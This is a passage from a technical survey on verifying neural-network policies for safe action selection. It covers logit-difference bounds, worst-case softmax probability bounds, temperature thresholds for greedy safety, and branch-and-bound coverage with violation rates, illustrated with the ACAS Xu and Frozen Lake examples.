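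Bounding the difference between the logits directly repairs this. The last layer of a policy network is linear, so it computes $z = Wh + b$ from the last hidden values $h$. Let $W_a$ be the row of weights for safe action $a$ and $W_c$ the row for unsafe action $c$. Then

$$z_a - z_c = (W_a - W_c)\,h + (b_a - b_c),$$

which is again a linear layer, with one output. If the hidden values lie in a box with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$, the centre-and-radius formula gives the lower bound

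$$(W_a - W_c)\,\mu + (b_a - b_c) - \sum_j |W_{aj} - W_{cj}|\, r_j .$$

If this bound is positive, $a$ beats $c$ throughout. In the example, both actions have weight 1 on $x$, so the weights cancel and the bound is exactly 1.

Computing two separate intervals and subtracting them, $\underline{z}_a - \overline{z}_c$, gives the same expression except that $|W_{aj}| + |W_{cj}|$ replaces $|W_{aj} - W_{cj}|$. The second quantity is never larger than the first, so merging the comparison into the last layer never makes the bound worse. How much it helps depends on signs. A hidden unit whose two weights have opposite signs contributes no improvement. One whose weights have the same sign improves the bound by

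$$2 \min(|W_{aj}|, |W_{cj}|)\, r_j .$$

The gain comes from hidden units that raise or lower both logits together. Separate intervals for the logits include these units' uncertainty twice, although it partly cancels when the logits are compared.

The hand-worked network shows the benefit of bounding the difference between logits directly. Its logits are $z_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $z_2 = h_1 - h_2$, so $h_1$ cancels and their difference is $2h_2$. With a sensor error of $\epsilon$, the lowest possible $h_2$ is $1 - 2\epsilon$, so the difference is at least $2 - 4\epsilon$. This is positive for every error below 0.5, twice the limit that separate intervals could certify.

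Merging still works when the weights vary. With the input fixed at $(1, 0)$ and every weight uncertain by 0.1, both hidden values lie in $[0.9, 1.1]$. Bounding the logits separately gives $z_1$ a lead of at least $1.62 - 0.40 = 1.22$. In the merged layer, the weight on $h_1$ is the difference of two independent weights near 1, so it lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$, and the weight on $h_2$ lies in $[1.8, 2.2]$. The lead is therefore at least $0.9 \times 1.8 - 1.1 \times 0.2 = 1.40$, which is the exact minimum. Merging cancels uncertainty in the hidden values, which both rows share, but not in the rows' weights, which are independent.

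Gowal and colleagues introduced the merged layer to interval training under the name "elision of the last layer", and it is now routine. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), the CROWN-IBP paper, assumes that the last weight matrix already contains the comparisons. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) also merge the comparisons into the last layer before computing any bounds.

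A classifier needs one merged output for each wrong class, but a policy can have several safe actions, so it needs one for each pair of a safe and an unsafe action. Four moves require at most four merged outputs, while 50 safe and 50 unsafe actions require 2,500, compared with 100 intervals if each action is bounded separately. The state passes if there is a safe action whose logit minus that of each unsafe action has a positive lower bound. Merging removes only the imprecision added by the last layer, so the bounds can still be loose if the box of hidden values contains combinations that no input produces.

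### When no single safe action always wins

Merging does not remove the second failure. For example, suppose two safe actions have logits $x$ and $-x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, and an unsafe action always has logit −0.5. The higher safe logit is $|x|$, which is at least 0, so a safe action always leads the unsafe one by at least 0.5.

Both safe intervals are $[-1, 1]$, and the dominance test fails because −1 is below −0.5. The merged comparisons, $x + 0.5$ and $-x + 0.5$, each range over $[-0.5, 1.5]$, so neither stays positive. These bounds are exact too. The first safe action loses to the unsafe one when $x$ is below −0.5, and the second loses when $x$ is above 0.5, but they never both lose at the same input. The test requires a single safe action that wins at every input, while the property requires only that some safe action wins at each input, possibly a different one each time.

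A robot with an obstacle straight ahead is in this position, because it may turn either way. Marzari and colleagues use it as their standard example and write the requirement as

$$\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0,$$

where $y_0$ is the score for forward and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores for left and right. A sensible policy might turn left when the obstacle is slightly to the right and right when it is slightly to the left. An interval that covers both situations then lets neither turn dominate. The trouble is likely to be common in policies with several good options, and it gets worse as the set of inputs grows.

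Splitting the range of $x$ at zero fixes the example, since the first action wins on one half and the second on the other. Averaging the safe logits also works, without a split. The highest safe logit is never lower than an average of the safe logits, and here the average of $x$ and $-x$ is 0 for every $x$. Since 0 exceeds −0.5, some safe action always wins. An average of logits is linear, so a verifier can merge this comparison into the last layer like any other.

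The average need not be an equal one. For weights $\lambda_a \ge 0$ that add up to 1,

$$\max_{a} z_a - z_c \;\ge\; \sum_a \lambda_a z_a - z_c ,$$

where $a$ runs over the safe actions. The minimax theorem, a standard result of game theory, implies that for a fixed last layer, a box of hidden values and one unsafe action, the best choice of $\lambda$ makes the lower bound on the right exactly equal to the smallest lead over the box. Finding that choice is a linear program. With several unsafe actions, the verifier solves one program for each. The ordinary merged test is the special case in which $\lambda$ puts all its weight on one safe action, the same one for every unsafe action.

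### From output ranges to action rankings

Requirements about which action a network ranks first are older than interval certificates for policies. An early set concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It originally used a table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers explored replacing with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score, so a safe advisory must score lower than every unsafe one, rather than higher.

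In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used an exact solver for ReLU networks to check ten properties of this system. The first property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. But the system advises the action with the lowest score, so a limit on one score does not determine the advice. With a score of 1,400, "clear of conflict" could rank anywhere from best to worst, depending on the other four scores.

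Under the third property, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is directly ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and flying towards the drone. The solver proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours in total. Here, clear of conflict is the unsafe action and the four turns are safe. To pass a dominance test, a single turn's highest possible score would have to be below the lowest possible score for clear of conflict.

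Other ACAS Xu properties compare groups of advisories. One forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large but allows the other three advisories. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing networks that break such rules, expresses this as a requirement that the lower of the two strong-turn scores exceed the lowest of the other three. Reluplex timed out on this property, which covers distances up to 60,760 feet and every possible angle. It found an input that violates another property, which allows only clear of conflict or a weak left turn.

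Interval-based tools mostly checked whether a single output stayed within a fixed range, such as whether a motor's speed stayed below a limit. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, pointed out that this check doesn't suit an agent that takes the highest-scoring action, because its choice depends on how the scores compare, not on their absolute values. They instead required $y_i < y_j$, where $y_i$ is the score of an unsafe action and $y_j$ the score of a safe one. Their dominance test uses a rule from Ramon Moore's interval arithmetic of the 1960s: if $y_i$ lies in $[a, b]$, $y_j$ lies in $[c, d]$ and $b < c$, then $y_i < y_j$.

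Their follow-up, *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), calls such requirements "safe-decision properties". For example, a drone with an obstacle within 7 centimetres on its right and free space elsewhere must prefer turning left to turning right. According to the paper, the older tools can handle simple rankings only if somebody modifies the network by hand, which also adds computation. One such modification would be to add an output equal to the difference between two scores, since requiring that output to be greater than zero gives it a fixed range.

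Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, applied the same rule to a simulated surgical robot that lifts fat tissue to expose a kidney tumour. The robot must stay inside a safe workspace. Their agent selects the highest-scoring action "with some stochasticity", and a proof about the ranking does not cover that randomness.

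Overlapping intervals are a problem in all three works. The property holds if the safe interval lies entirely above the unsafe one, and it fails for every input in the set if the safe interval lies entirely below. If the two overlap, neither conclusion follows. Corsi and colleagues illustrate this with two curves whose ranges overlap even though one curve always stays below the other.

A policy with safe logit $x+1$ and unsafe logit $x$ is safe for every $x$ between −2 and 2, and the exact intervals of its logits are $[-1, 3]$ and $[-2, 2]$. A policy with the same safe logit but unsafe logit $-x$ has the same intervals, yet it prefers the unsafe action whenever $x$ is below −0.5. A test that uses only these intervals therefore cannot tell the two policies apart. All three works address this by dividing the input range and testing each part separately.

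The 2020 work also replaced propagation with sampling to avoid wide intervals. It ran the network on sample points (20 in one comparison) and took the highest and lowest outputs as the bounds. For one network, the output's true range was 0.0091 wide, as estimated from ten million points. The formal tool Neurify returned a range 11 wide, more than a thousand times too wide, while sampling returned one 0.0063 wide. On three ACAS Xu properties, sampling estimated the share of safe inputs to within 1% of Neurify's figure and was about five times faster.

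However, sampled ranges are too narrow, so an unsafe policy can pass a dominance test. If an unsafe action wins on 1% of the inputs, 20 random points all miss those inputs 82% of the time, and the sampled intervals may then look separated. Corsi and colleagues therefore offer the method as a way to compare trained models, not as a proof.

Other work in 2020 used bounds to keep an agent's choice unchanged when its observations are slightly wrong, which amounts to labelling the action it would normally take as the only safe one. For the video game Pong, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) reports a guarantee that no action changed in any frame of the test runs, so the score could not change either. This is stricter than safety requires, because an agent that switches from one safe action to another would fail.

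The agent can also learn to keep the intervals apart. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) adds a training penalty for overlap between the actions' value intervals, much as Zhao and colleagues later did for their radio receiver. The penalty is smaller when two actions have similar values, on the reasoning that swapping one good action for another loses little reward. That reasoning does not carry over to safety, because a safe action and an unsafe one can earn similar rewards. Their values are then close and the penalty is small, even though their overlap makes the dominance test fail.

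## Worst-case logit vectors and bounds on action probabilities

The dominance test proves which kind of action comes first, but a sampling agent sometimes takes the action that comes second or fourth. For such an agent, the number to bound is the safe mass, the total probability of the safe actions in a state. Let $P$ be the sum of the safe actions' exponentiated logits and $Q$ the same sum for the unsafe ones:

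$$P = \sum_{a \text{ safe}} e^{z_a/\tau}, \qquad Q = \sum_{c \text{ unsafe}} e^{z_c/\tau}, \qquad m = \frac{P}{P+Q} = \frac{1}{1 + Q/P}.$$

The safe mass is $m$, and the agent takes an unsafe action with probability $1-m$.

### The corner where safe mass is lowest

Whatever the other logits are, raising a safe logit increases only $P$, so the safe mass rises, and raising an unsafe logit increases only $Q$, so the safe mass falls. Over a box of logits, the safe mass is therefore lowest when every safe logit is at its lower bound and every unsafe logit is at its upper bound. This is the worst-case logit vector $w$. Since $w$ lies in the box, the safe mass at $w$ is the exact minimum over the box.

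In the four-action example, $w = (2.0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.2)$. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 1.65, 1.65 and 3.32, so $P = 9.04$, $Q = 4.97$ and the safe mass is about 0.645. The policy passes the dominance test, but an agent that samples its actions from the same network could take an unsafe action on up to 35% of its visits to this state. This risk is per decision and can accumulate over a run. At the opposite corner of the box the safe mass is 0.980, so the intervals bound the chance of an unsafe action between 2% and 35%.

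In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) proved a more general result for verifying transformers, which use softmax inside their layers as well as at the output. They minimize a weighted sum of the softmax probabilities, which equals the safe mass when safe actions have coefficient 1 and unsafe ones have coefficient 0. The sum is monotonic in each logit with the others fixed, so some corner of the box always gives the minimum. A box with $n$ actions has $2^n$ corners, but the verifier needs to check only $n+1$ of them. It sorts the actions by coefficient, sets the logits of those with the lowest coefficients to their upper bounds and the rest to their lower bounds, and tries every cut-off. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also show that no sound method that uses only the intervals can return a better bound.

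The general version matters when some unsafe actions do more harm than others. Suppose action C has a harm of 1 and action D a harm of 10. At $w$ the expected harm is 2.49. If C's logit is at its lower bound of −1.0 instead, the expected harm rises to 2.64, although the agent is less likely to take an unsafe action. This happens because C is less harmful than the average, and raising its logit takes some probability away from D. When harms differ, $w$ may therefore not be the worst case, and the verifier has to try the cut-offs.

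### The same vector in a training loss

The 2018 training loss of Gowal and colleagues for image classifiers combines the ordinary logits $z$ with the worst-case vector $w$:

$$L = \kappa\, \ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, \ell(w, y).$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to $y$. The first term rewards correct answers on the original image, and the second rewards them in the worst case the intervals allow. Training starts with $\kappa = 1$, so only the first term counts, and slowly lowers $\kappa$ to $1/2$, a final value that worked well on all four image datasets tested.

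If the correct class is the only safe action and the temperature is 1, the second term equals $-\log m$ at the worst-case vector. Training that reduces this term therefore raises the guaranteed minimum probability of the safe action. For a policy with several safe actions, the natural counterpart is the negative logarithm of their worst-case total probability.

### How large a lead a sampling agent needs

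The dominance margin $\delta$ is the best safe lower bound minus the highest unsafe upper bound. With $U$ unsafe actions, $P$ is at least the exponential of that one safe bound, and $Q$ is at most $U$ times the exponential of that unsafe bound. Hence

$$m \ge \frac{1}{1 + U e^{-\delta/\tau}}.$$

In the example, $\delta = 0.8$, so this lower bound is 0.527. The exact minimum is higher, at 0.645, because its calculation also includes B and uses C's own upper bound instead of D's.

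The formula shows how little a positive margin can mean for sampling. Take one safe action with a lower bound of 2.0 and a hundred unsafe actions with upper bounds of 1.2. The dominance test still passes with a margin of 0.8, yet the agent may sample an unsafe action 98% of the time. To keep that probability at or below $p$, it is enough that

$$\delta \ge \tau \ln \frac{U(1-p)}{p}.$$

With two unsafe actions at temperature 1, limiting their total probability to 1% requires a margin of 5.3, and limiting it to one in a million requires 14.5. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of unsafe actions, and halving the temperature halves it.

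### Bounds for a single action

Sometimes the question concerns one particular action. Its probability rises with its own logit and falls with every other logit, so it is highest when that action is at its upper bound and all the others, safe or unsafe, are at their lower bounds:

$$\pi_j \le \frac{e^{\overline{z}_j/\tau}}{e^{\overline{z}_j/\tau} + \sum_{k \ne j} e^{\underline{z}_k/\tau}}.$$

Setting an action's logit to its lower bound and all other logits to their upper bounds gives the lower limit on that action's probability. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes lower and upper limits for whole groups of states. Its solver handles linear constraints and whole-number variables, so it cannot bound the probabilities directly, because softmax is nonlinear. The solver bounds the logits, and a separate step uses those bounds to calculate a lower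 and an upper probability for each action.

In the example at temperature 1, D's probability is highest for the logits $(2.0, 0.5, -1.0, 1.2)$, where it is 0.261, and C's is highest for $(2.0, 0.5, 0.5, -2.0)$, where it is 0.152. These limits add up to 0.413, but the two actions can have a combined probability of at most 0.355. Each limit is exact, but both can't be reached at once because each requires the other action's logit to be at its lowest. The combined maximum occurs at $w$, where D has probability 0.237 and C has 0.118.

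Anisimov and colleagues plot the action probabilities at the worst-case logit vector for each cell of Frozen Lake. The safe actions' bars add up to the minimum safe mass, but an unsafe action's bar shows that action's maximum probability only if it is the only unsafe action in the cell. On the non-slippery map, every safety-critical cell has just one unsafe action except cell 6, which lies between two holes.

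Adding up separate limits also gives a poor bound on the safe mass. A has a probability of at least 0.439 and B of at least 0.062, which guarantees only 0.501. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) improves such sums for a language model's attention over words, which is also a softmax, by using the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Applied here, its rule subtracts the unsafe actions' upper limits from 1 and gives 0.587. This is still below the exact 0.645 because turning the logit box into separate probability intervals loses information.

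Verifiers of transformers have often lost information in this way, because they bounded the softmax function with simpler functions before combining its outputs. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tightened the first step by replacing the straight-line bounds of earlier work with curved ones, convex from below and concave from above, that optimisation software can still handle. Rezazadeh and Davoodi instead minimise the weighted sum directly. On synthetic boxes with four scores, their method certified 18.0% of cases, against 12.8% for one of the curved bounds. On small transformers that tell handwritten zeros from ones, replacing the straight-line bounds raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at one noise level. The gain was largest where the score intervals were wide. This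 gain comes from attention layers rather than policies, but the method removes the same kind of loss that turned 0.645 into 0.501.

### A threshold that proves greedy safety

A high enough safe mass also guarantees that the greedy action is safe, but the threshold depends on the number of safe actions. If ten safe actions have probability 9% each and one unsafe action has 10%, the safe mass is 90%, but a greedy agent still takes the unsafe action.

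With $M$ safe actions, the threshold given by Anisimov and colleagues is

$$m > \frac{M}{1+M} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{the greedy action is safe.}$$

To prove this, suppose the safe mass $m$ exceeds the threshold. The most probable safe action has at least the average probability of the $M$ safe actions, $m/M$, which is more than $1/(1+M)$. The unsafe actions have total probability $1-m$, which is less than $1/(1+M)$, so each of them is less probable than the most probable safe action.

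If the safe mass exceeds the threshold at $w$, it exceeds the threshold everywhere in the box, and every policy the box covers is safe under greedy deployment.

No lower threshold that depends only on $M$ would work. If $M$ safe actions and one unsafe action all have probability $1/(1+M)$, the safe mass is $M/(1+M)$, and moving any probability from the safe actions to the unsafe one makes the unsafe action the most likely. The threshold is 1/2 for one safe action, 2/3 for two and 10/11 for ten, so it becomes very strict in states with many safe actions.

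A policy can fail the test even when its greedy action is safe. Anisimov and colleagues give the case of one safe action with probability 0.25 and four unsafe ones with 0.1875 each. The safe action is the most probable, although the safe mass is only half the threshold of 0.5. (Their formal statement of this property has an arrow meaning "implies" where it should read "does not imply".) With $U$ unsafe actions, a safe mass below $1/(1+U)$ guarantees that the greedy action is unsafe, by the same averaging argument with the roles of safe and unsafe actions swapped. With two safe and two unsafe actions, a safe mass between 1/3 and 2/3 does not determine whether the greedy action is safe.

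When these numbers are computed at $w$, only the upper threshold proves anything about the network. A very low safe mass at $w$ shows that the box contains a logit vector that ranks an unsafe action highest, but the network may never produce that vector.

Anisimov and colleagues use a single threshold for all states, based on the state with the most safe actions. On the non-slippery lake, most safety-critical cells have three safe actions, so the threshold is 0.75 everywhere. A threshold of 0.667 would be enough for cell 6, which has only two safe actions.

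### The effect of temperature

The four-action example has two safe actions and a threshold of 0.667. At temperature 1 its lowest safe mass is 0.645, so it narrowly fails. At lower temperatures it passes:

| Temperature | Lowest safe mass | Highest chance of an unsafe action | Above 0.667? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.511 | 48.9% | no |
| 1 | 0.645 | 35.5% | no |
| 0.5 | 0.807 | 19.3% | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.959 | 4.1% | yes |
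| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.03% | yes |

The switch comes at a temperature of about 0.89. The dominance test passes throughout, because it compares the logits themselves.

Greedy actions do not depend on temperature either, so a verifier that wants to prove greedy safety may run the safe-mass test at any temperature it likes. A pass at one temperature is enough. This freedom closes the gap between the two tests. If the dominance test passes, the margin formula shows that the safe mass at $w$ approaches 1 as the temperature falls, so it must cross the threshold somewhere, at the latest when

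$$\tau < \frac{\delta}{\ln(UM)}$$

For a given box, the dominance test passes exactly when the safe-mass test passes at some temperature. With one safe and one unsafe action, passing the dominance test means the safe-mass test passes at every temperature. If the dominance test fails, an unsafe action has the highest logit at $w$, alone or tied, and the safe mass there cannot exceed the threshold at any temperature.

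Anisimov and colleagues search for the smallest value of $T$ between 10 and 1,000 that satisfies the threshold. Presumably $T$ multiplies the logits, which corresponds to temperatures between 0.1 and 0.001. Dividing the logits by such large numbers would make the probabilities almost equal, and searching for the smallest $T$ that passes would make little sense.

If a deployed policy samples its actions, a bound on the probability of an unsafe action must be stated for a particular temperature. A policy that passes at temperature 0.1 has a small chance of sampling an unsafe action at that temperature, but an agent that samples at temperature 1 needs a separate calculation.

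Lowering the temperature does not always make a sampling agent safer. For example, an agent might have three safe actions with logits 1, −3 and −3 and an unsafe one with logit 0.9. At a very high temperature, all four are almost equally likely, and the agent picks the unsafe action about 25% of the time. At temperature 1, it rarely picks the two safe actions with logit −3, and the probability of the unsafe action rises to 47%. That probability falls to 27% at temperature 0.1 and below 1% at 0.02, where a logit lead of 0.1 is enough for the best safe action to be chosen almost every time.

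### Why use the weaker test at all

At a fixed temperature, the safe-mass test fails some boxes that the dominance test passes, and it takes more computation. Its advantage is that an optimiser can follow it. Whether the greedy action is safe is a yes-or-no matter, so a small change in the weights usually changes nothing and gives no hint of which direction is better. The safe mass responds to every logit:

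$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_a} = \frac{\pi_a (1-m)}{\tau} \ \text{ for safe } a, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_c} = -\frac{\pi_c\, m}{\tau} \ \text{ for unsafe } c.$$

Anisimov and colleagues need such gradients because they search for the largest region of weights that passes.

The dominance margin also has a gradient, except where two actions tie for the best safe or worst unsafe bound, but that gradient involves only two actions. In the example, it pushes D down and A up and ignores C until C's upper bound becomes the highest, when the direction changes abruptly. The better reasons for choosing the safe mass are that its gradient is smooth and pushes both unsafe actions down from the start, in proportion to their probabilities, and that it also limits the risk when the deployed policy samples its actions.

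At low temperatures the test is accurate, but it loses its smoothness and its gradient becomes too small to be useful. In the example, a small rise in D's logit lowers the safe mass at a rate of 0.15 at temperature 1, 0.25 at 0.5, 0.003 at 0.1, and about $10^{-33}$ at 0.01. The vanishing gradient would explain why the search takes the smallest multiplier that passes instead of the largest.

### More safe mass can mean an unsafe greedy action

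It would be convenient if every increase in safe mass brought a policy closer to greedy safety. Anisimov and colleagues show that this is false with three actions, of which only the third is unsafe:

| Policy | First action (safe) | Second action (safe) | Third action (unsafe) | Safe mass | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | safe |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | unsafe |
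| 3 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | safe |

From policy 1 to policy 2, the total probability of the safe actions rises by 0.01, because the first safe action loses 0.07 and the second gains 0.08. The first was the most probable action under policy 1, but under policy 2 it is less probable than the unsafe action. An agent that samples its actions is slightly less likely to choose the unsafe action under policy 2, but a greedy agent now chooses it and walks into the hole.

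All three policies have a safe mass below the threshold of 0.667. Above that threshold, a greedy agent cannot choose an unsafe action. An optimiser that uses safe mass to protect a greedy agent must therefore keep it above the threshold, since making it as high as possible does not guarantee that it gets there.

An optimiser that could adjust each logit freely would never make such a move by following the gradient of the safe mass. The gradient raises the most probable safe logit fastest and lowers all the unsafe ones, so that safe action's lead over them grows. In a network, however, the logits share weights, so a step that raises the second action's logit may lower the first's. Training for reward also changes those weights. The counterexample shows that such a move is possible, but not how often it happens in training.

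### Tighter bounds from differences between logits

All these limits treat the logits as independent. To improve on them, a verifier has to know something about how the logits move together. Softmax makes this easy to use, because a probability depends only on differences between logits:

$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne j} e^{(z_k - z_j)/\tau}}.$$

For the earlier policy with safe logit $x+1$ and unsafe logit $x$, the logit intervals give the worst-case vector $(-1, 2)$, and so a lower bound of 0.047 on the probability of the safe action at temperature 1. The exact probability is 0.731, because the logits always differ by 1.

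The same idea works for safe mass with any number of actions. Let $d_{ac}$ be a proven lower bound on $z_a - z_c$ for safe action $a$ and unsafe action $c$. Dividing each term of $Q$ by $P$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c} \dfrac{1}{\sum_{a} e^{d_{ac}/\tau}}}.$$

If the verifier has only separate intervals, then $d_{ac} = \underline{z}_a - \overline{z}_c$ and the formula returns the safe mass at $w$. A tighter bound on any difference can only raise the result, and merging the comparison into the last layer gives such bounds. In the two-layer network worked by hand, the first action is safe, the second is unsafe, and the sensor error is 0.1. Separate intervals guarantee the safe action a lead of 1.2 and a safe mass of 0.769. The merged layer raises the guaranteed lead to 1.6 and the safe mass to 0.832, which is exact.

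Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep track of the differences through more of the network by representing each attention score as a polynomial in variables that all the scores share. Subtracting one score from another then cancels the common terms before any interval is computed. On a small transformer, the method certified which word receives the most attention in about as many cases as possible, given the upper limit set by the strongest attacks, at all six noise levels tested. CROWN, which is based on linear bounds, certified about 28 percentage points fewer on average.

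To turn a difference into an exact range for the softmax formula, the method minimises and maximises a quadratic polynomial over a box by running a local search from several starting points. This search can miss the true minimum or maximum, which would make the range too narrow and the probability bound unsound. For rankings, the method also provides a closed formula that is always sound but sometimes looser.

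Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, carry the shared variables through softmax. They start from the exact logit differences, build each probability from one-variable functions such as the sigmoid, and replace each function with a polynomial that has a proven error bound. The resulting probabilities still depend on the shared variables, so subtracting one from another accounts for one falling as the other rises. They use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a whole interval, instead of the more common Taylor polynomials, which fit best at one point. The Taylor series of a sigmoid with temperature $\tau$ around its midpoint converges only within a distance of $\pi\tau$, so Taylor polynomials work over a smaller range as the temperature falls.

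Xie and Alanwar test three logits centred on 1.5, 0 and −1, each uncertain by ±$r$, and ask how large $r$ can be before the first probability might no longer be the highest. Ordinary interval arithmetic proves the ranking up to 0.456, and their method up to about 0.62. The dominance test gives the exact answer, 0.750, because the first logit stays ahead as long as $1.5 - r > r$. Comparing even the exact bounds on each action's probability would prove the ranking only up to about 0.69. For a question about ranking, it is therefore best to leave out softmax and compare the logits directly, as Zhang and colleagues do.

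Enclosures of softmax are useful when the probability itself matters. In another test, on a trained three-class classifier, Xie and Alanwar measured how uncertain the logits could be while the winning class's probability still provably exceeded one half. Their method allowed, on average, 1.23 times as much uncertainty as Taylor polynomials of the same degree.

Bounding each difference separately can still fail when different safe actions have the highest logit at different inputs. With safe logits $x$ and $-x$, for $x$ between −1 and 1, and an unsafe logit of −0.5, the formula guarantees a safe mass of only 0.548 at temperature 1, below the threshold of 0.667. Averaging the safe logits helps here, as it did for the ranking. Because the exponential function is convex, $P$ is at least $M$ times the exponential of the average safe logit divided by the temperature. The average is 0, so $P \ge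 2$ and the safe mass is at least 0.767, which is the exact minimum and is above the threshold.

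## Covering every state

The dominance test and the safe-mass test each check one state or one box of states at a time. The property must hold in every safety-critical state, so the states and boxes that the verifier tests must together include all of them.

### Listing the states of a finite world

On the frozen lake, a short program can list the safety-critical states by checking whether each move in each cell is labeled unsafe. The non-slippery map has eight such states, and if all of them pass the dominance test, the property holds for the whole lake.

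The list is short because the state has only one variable, the agent's position. Suppose the holes can be anywhere except the start and the goal, and the network also takes the map as input. Each of the other 14 cells is then either ice or a hole, which adds 14 yes-or-no variables. Pairing every map with every cell the agent can move from gives $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ states, which a computer can test in seconds. On an eight-by-eight lake, the same count gives $2^{67}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ states. At a billion tests per second, testing them all would take more than 4,600 years. Leaving out states that are not safety-critical hardly helps, because at least three quarters of the states have a hole next to the agent.

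If $d$ variables take $k$ values each, there are $k^d$ states, so each new variable multiplies the number of states by $k$. Aircraft collision avoidance has the same difficulty. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) notes that the lookup tables behind such systems can grow very large. Even testing a replacement network at every table entry would not prove it safe, because aircraft also fly at distances and angles between the entries. Similarly, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) notes that simulations can only try a finite number of encounters.

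### Covering continuous states with boxes

When the state variables are continuous, the verifier can cover the state space with boxes, each defined by an interval for every variable. It propagates each box through the network to get logit intervals, then runs the dominance test on them. If every box passes, the policy is safe at every state the boxes contain. The boxes may overlap but must not leave gaps, and the safe action that dominates the unsafe ones may differ between boxes.

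The boxes only have to cover the safety-critical states. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* (2022) describes an algorithm that first finds the regions where the choice of action determines future safety. Checking the controller in those regions is enough to guarantee its safety in a large part of the state space.

The two-layer network worked by hand earlier shows how small the boxes may have to be. It ranks its actions correctly for every sensor error below 0.5, but separate logit intervals for a single box prove this only below 0.25. An error of 0.3 takes a grid of four equal boxes, 0.4 takes 25, 0.45 takes 100 and 0.49 takes 2,500. Near 0.5 the safe action's lead almost vanishes, so the intervals have to be very narrow to prove that it still leads. Merging the comparison into the last layer proves all of these cases with one box, so a tighter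 bound can avoid a lot of splitting.

### Branch and bound

A uniform grid uses small boxes even where a large one would pass. Branch and bound splits boxes only where necessary. The verifier starts with the whole region as one box and runs the dominance test. If the test passes, the box is finished. The box is also finished if some unsafe action's lower bound exceeds every safe action's upper bound, because the policy then acts unsafely throughout it. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box in two and tests each half. A single state where the policy acts unsafely is enough to refute the property, and the verifier may find one sooner by running the network at individual points.

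The policy with safe logits $x$ and $-x$ and an unsafe logit of −0.5 failed the test on the interval from −1 to 1, but one split at zero is enough to complete the proof. The first safe action passes the test on $[0, 1]$ and the second passes on $[-1, 0]$, so the proof takes three tests in total.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use branch and bound to find which action a policy takes in each region of the state space. For each action, they add a layer whose output is negative if the network picks that action and positive if it does not. The algorithm then halves boxes of states until the bounds determine the sign of this output or the boxes reach a chosen precision.

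In exact arithmetic, the dominance test can verify every policy that satisfies the property, given enough splitting. The difference between the highest safe logit and the highest unsafe logit varies continuously with the state, so over a closed region it has a minimum $\delta$, which is positive if the policy is safe. The logit intervals shrink as the boxes do. Once they are all narrower than $\delta/2$, the test proves that the safe action with the highest logit at a box's centre beats every unsafe action throughout the box. Splitting therefore makes the interval method complete, but the proof may require an enormous number of boxes.

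### The violation rate

If a policy is unsafe somewhere, a bare verdict of "violated" does not tell the engineer whether the problem affects a tiny corner of the region or half of it. In their 2020 study of semi-formal verification, Corsi and colleagues therefore introduced the violation rate, the share of the input region in which the policy breaks the rule:

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{vol}\{x \in \mathcal{X} : \text{the policy picks an unsafe action at } x\}}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal{X})}.$$

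The safe rate is the share of the state space in which the policy obeys the safety property, and the violation rate is the share in which it doesn't. Branch and bound computes both by adding up the volumes of the finished boxes.

Suppose the unsafe logit in the example above is 0.4 instead of −0.5. The policy then picks the unsafe action whenever $x$ is between −0.4 and 0.4, so the violation rate is 40%. After five rounds of halving and 19 tests, the boxes proved unsafe make up 37.5% of the range and those proved safe make up 56.25%. The other 6.25% is in two undecided boxes, one containing −0.4 and the other 0.4. The violation rate is therefore between 37.5% and 43.75%. Each further round tests four boxes and halves the undecided share, but the share never reaches zero because repeated halving never cuts exactly at −0.4 or 0.4.

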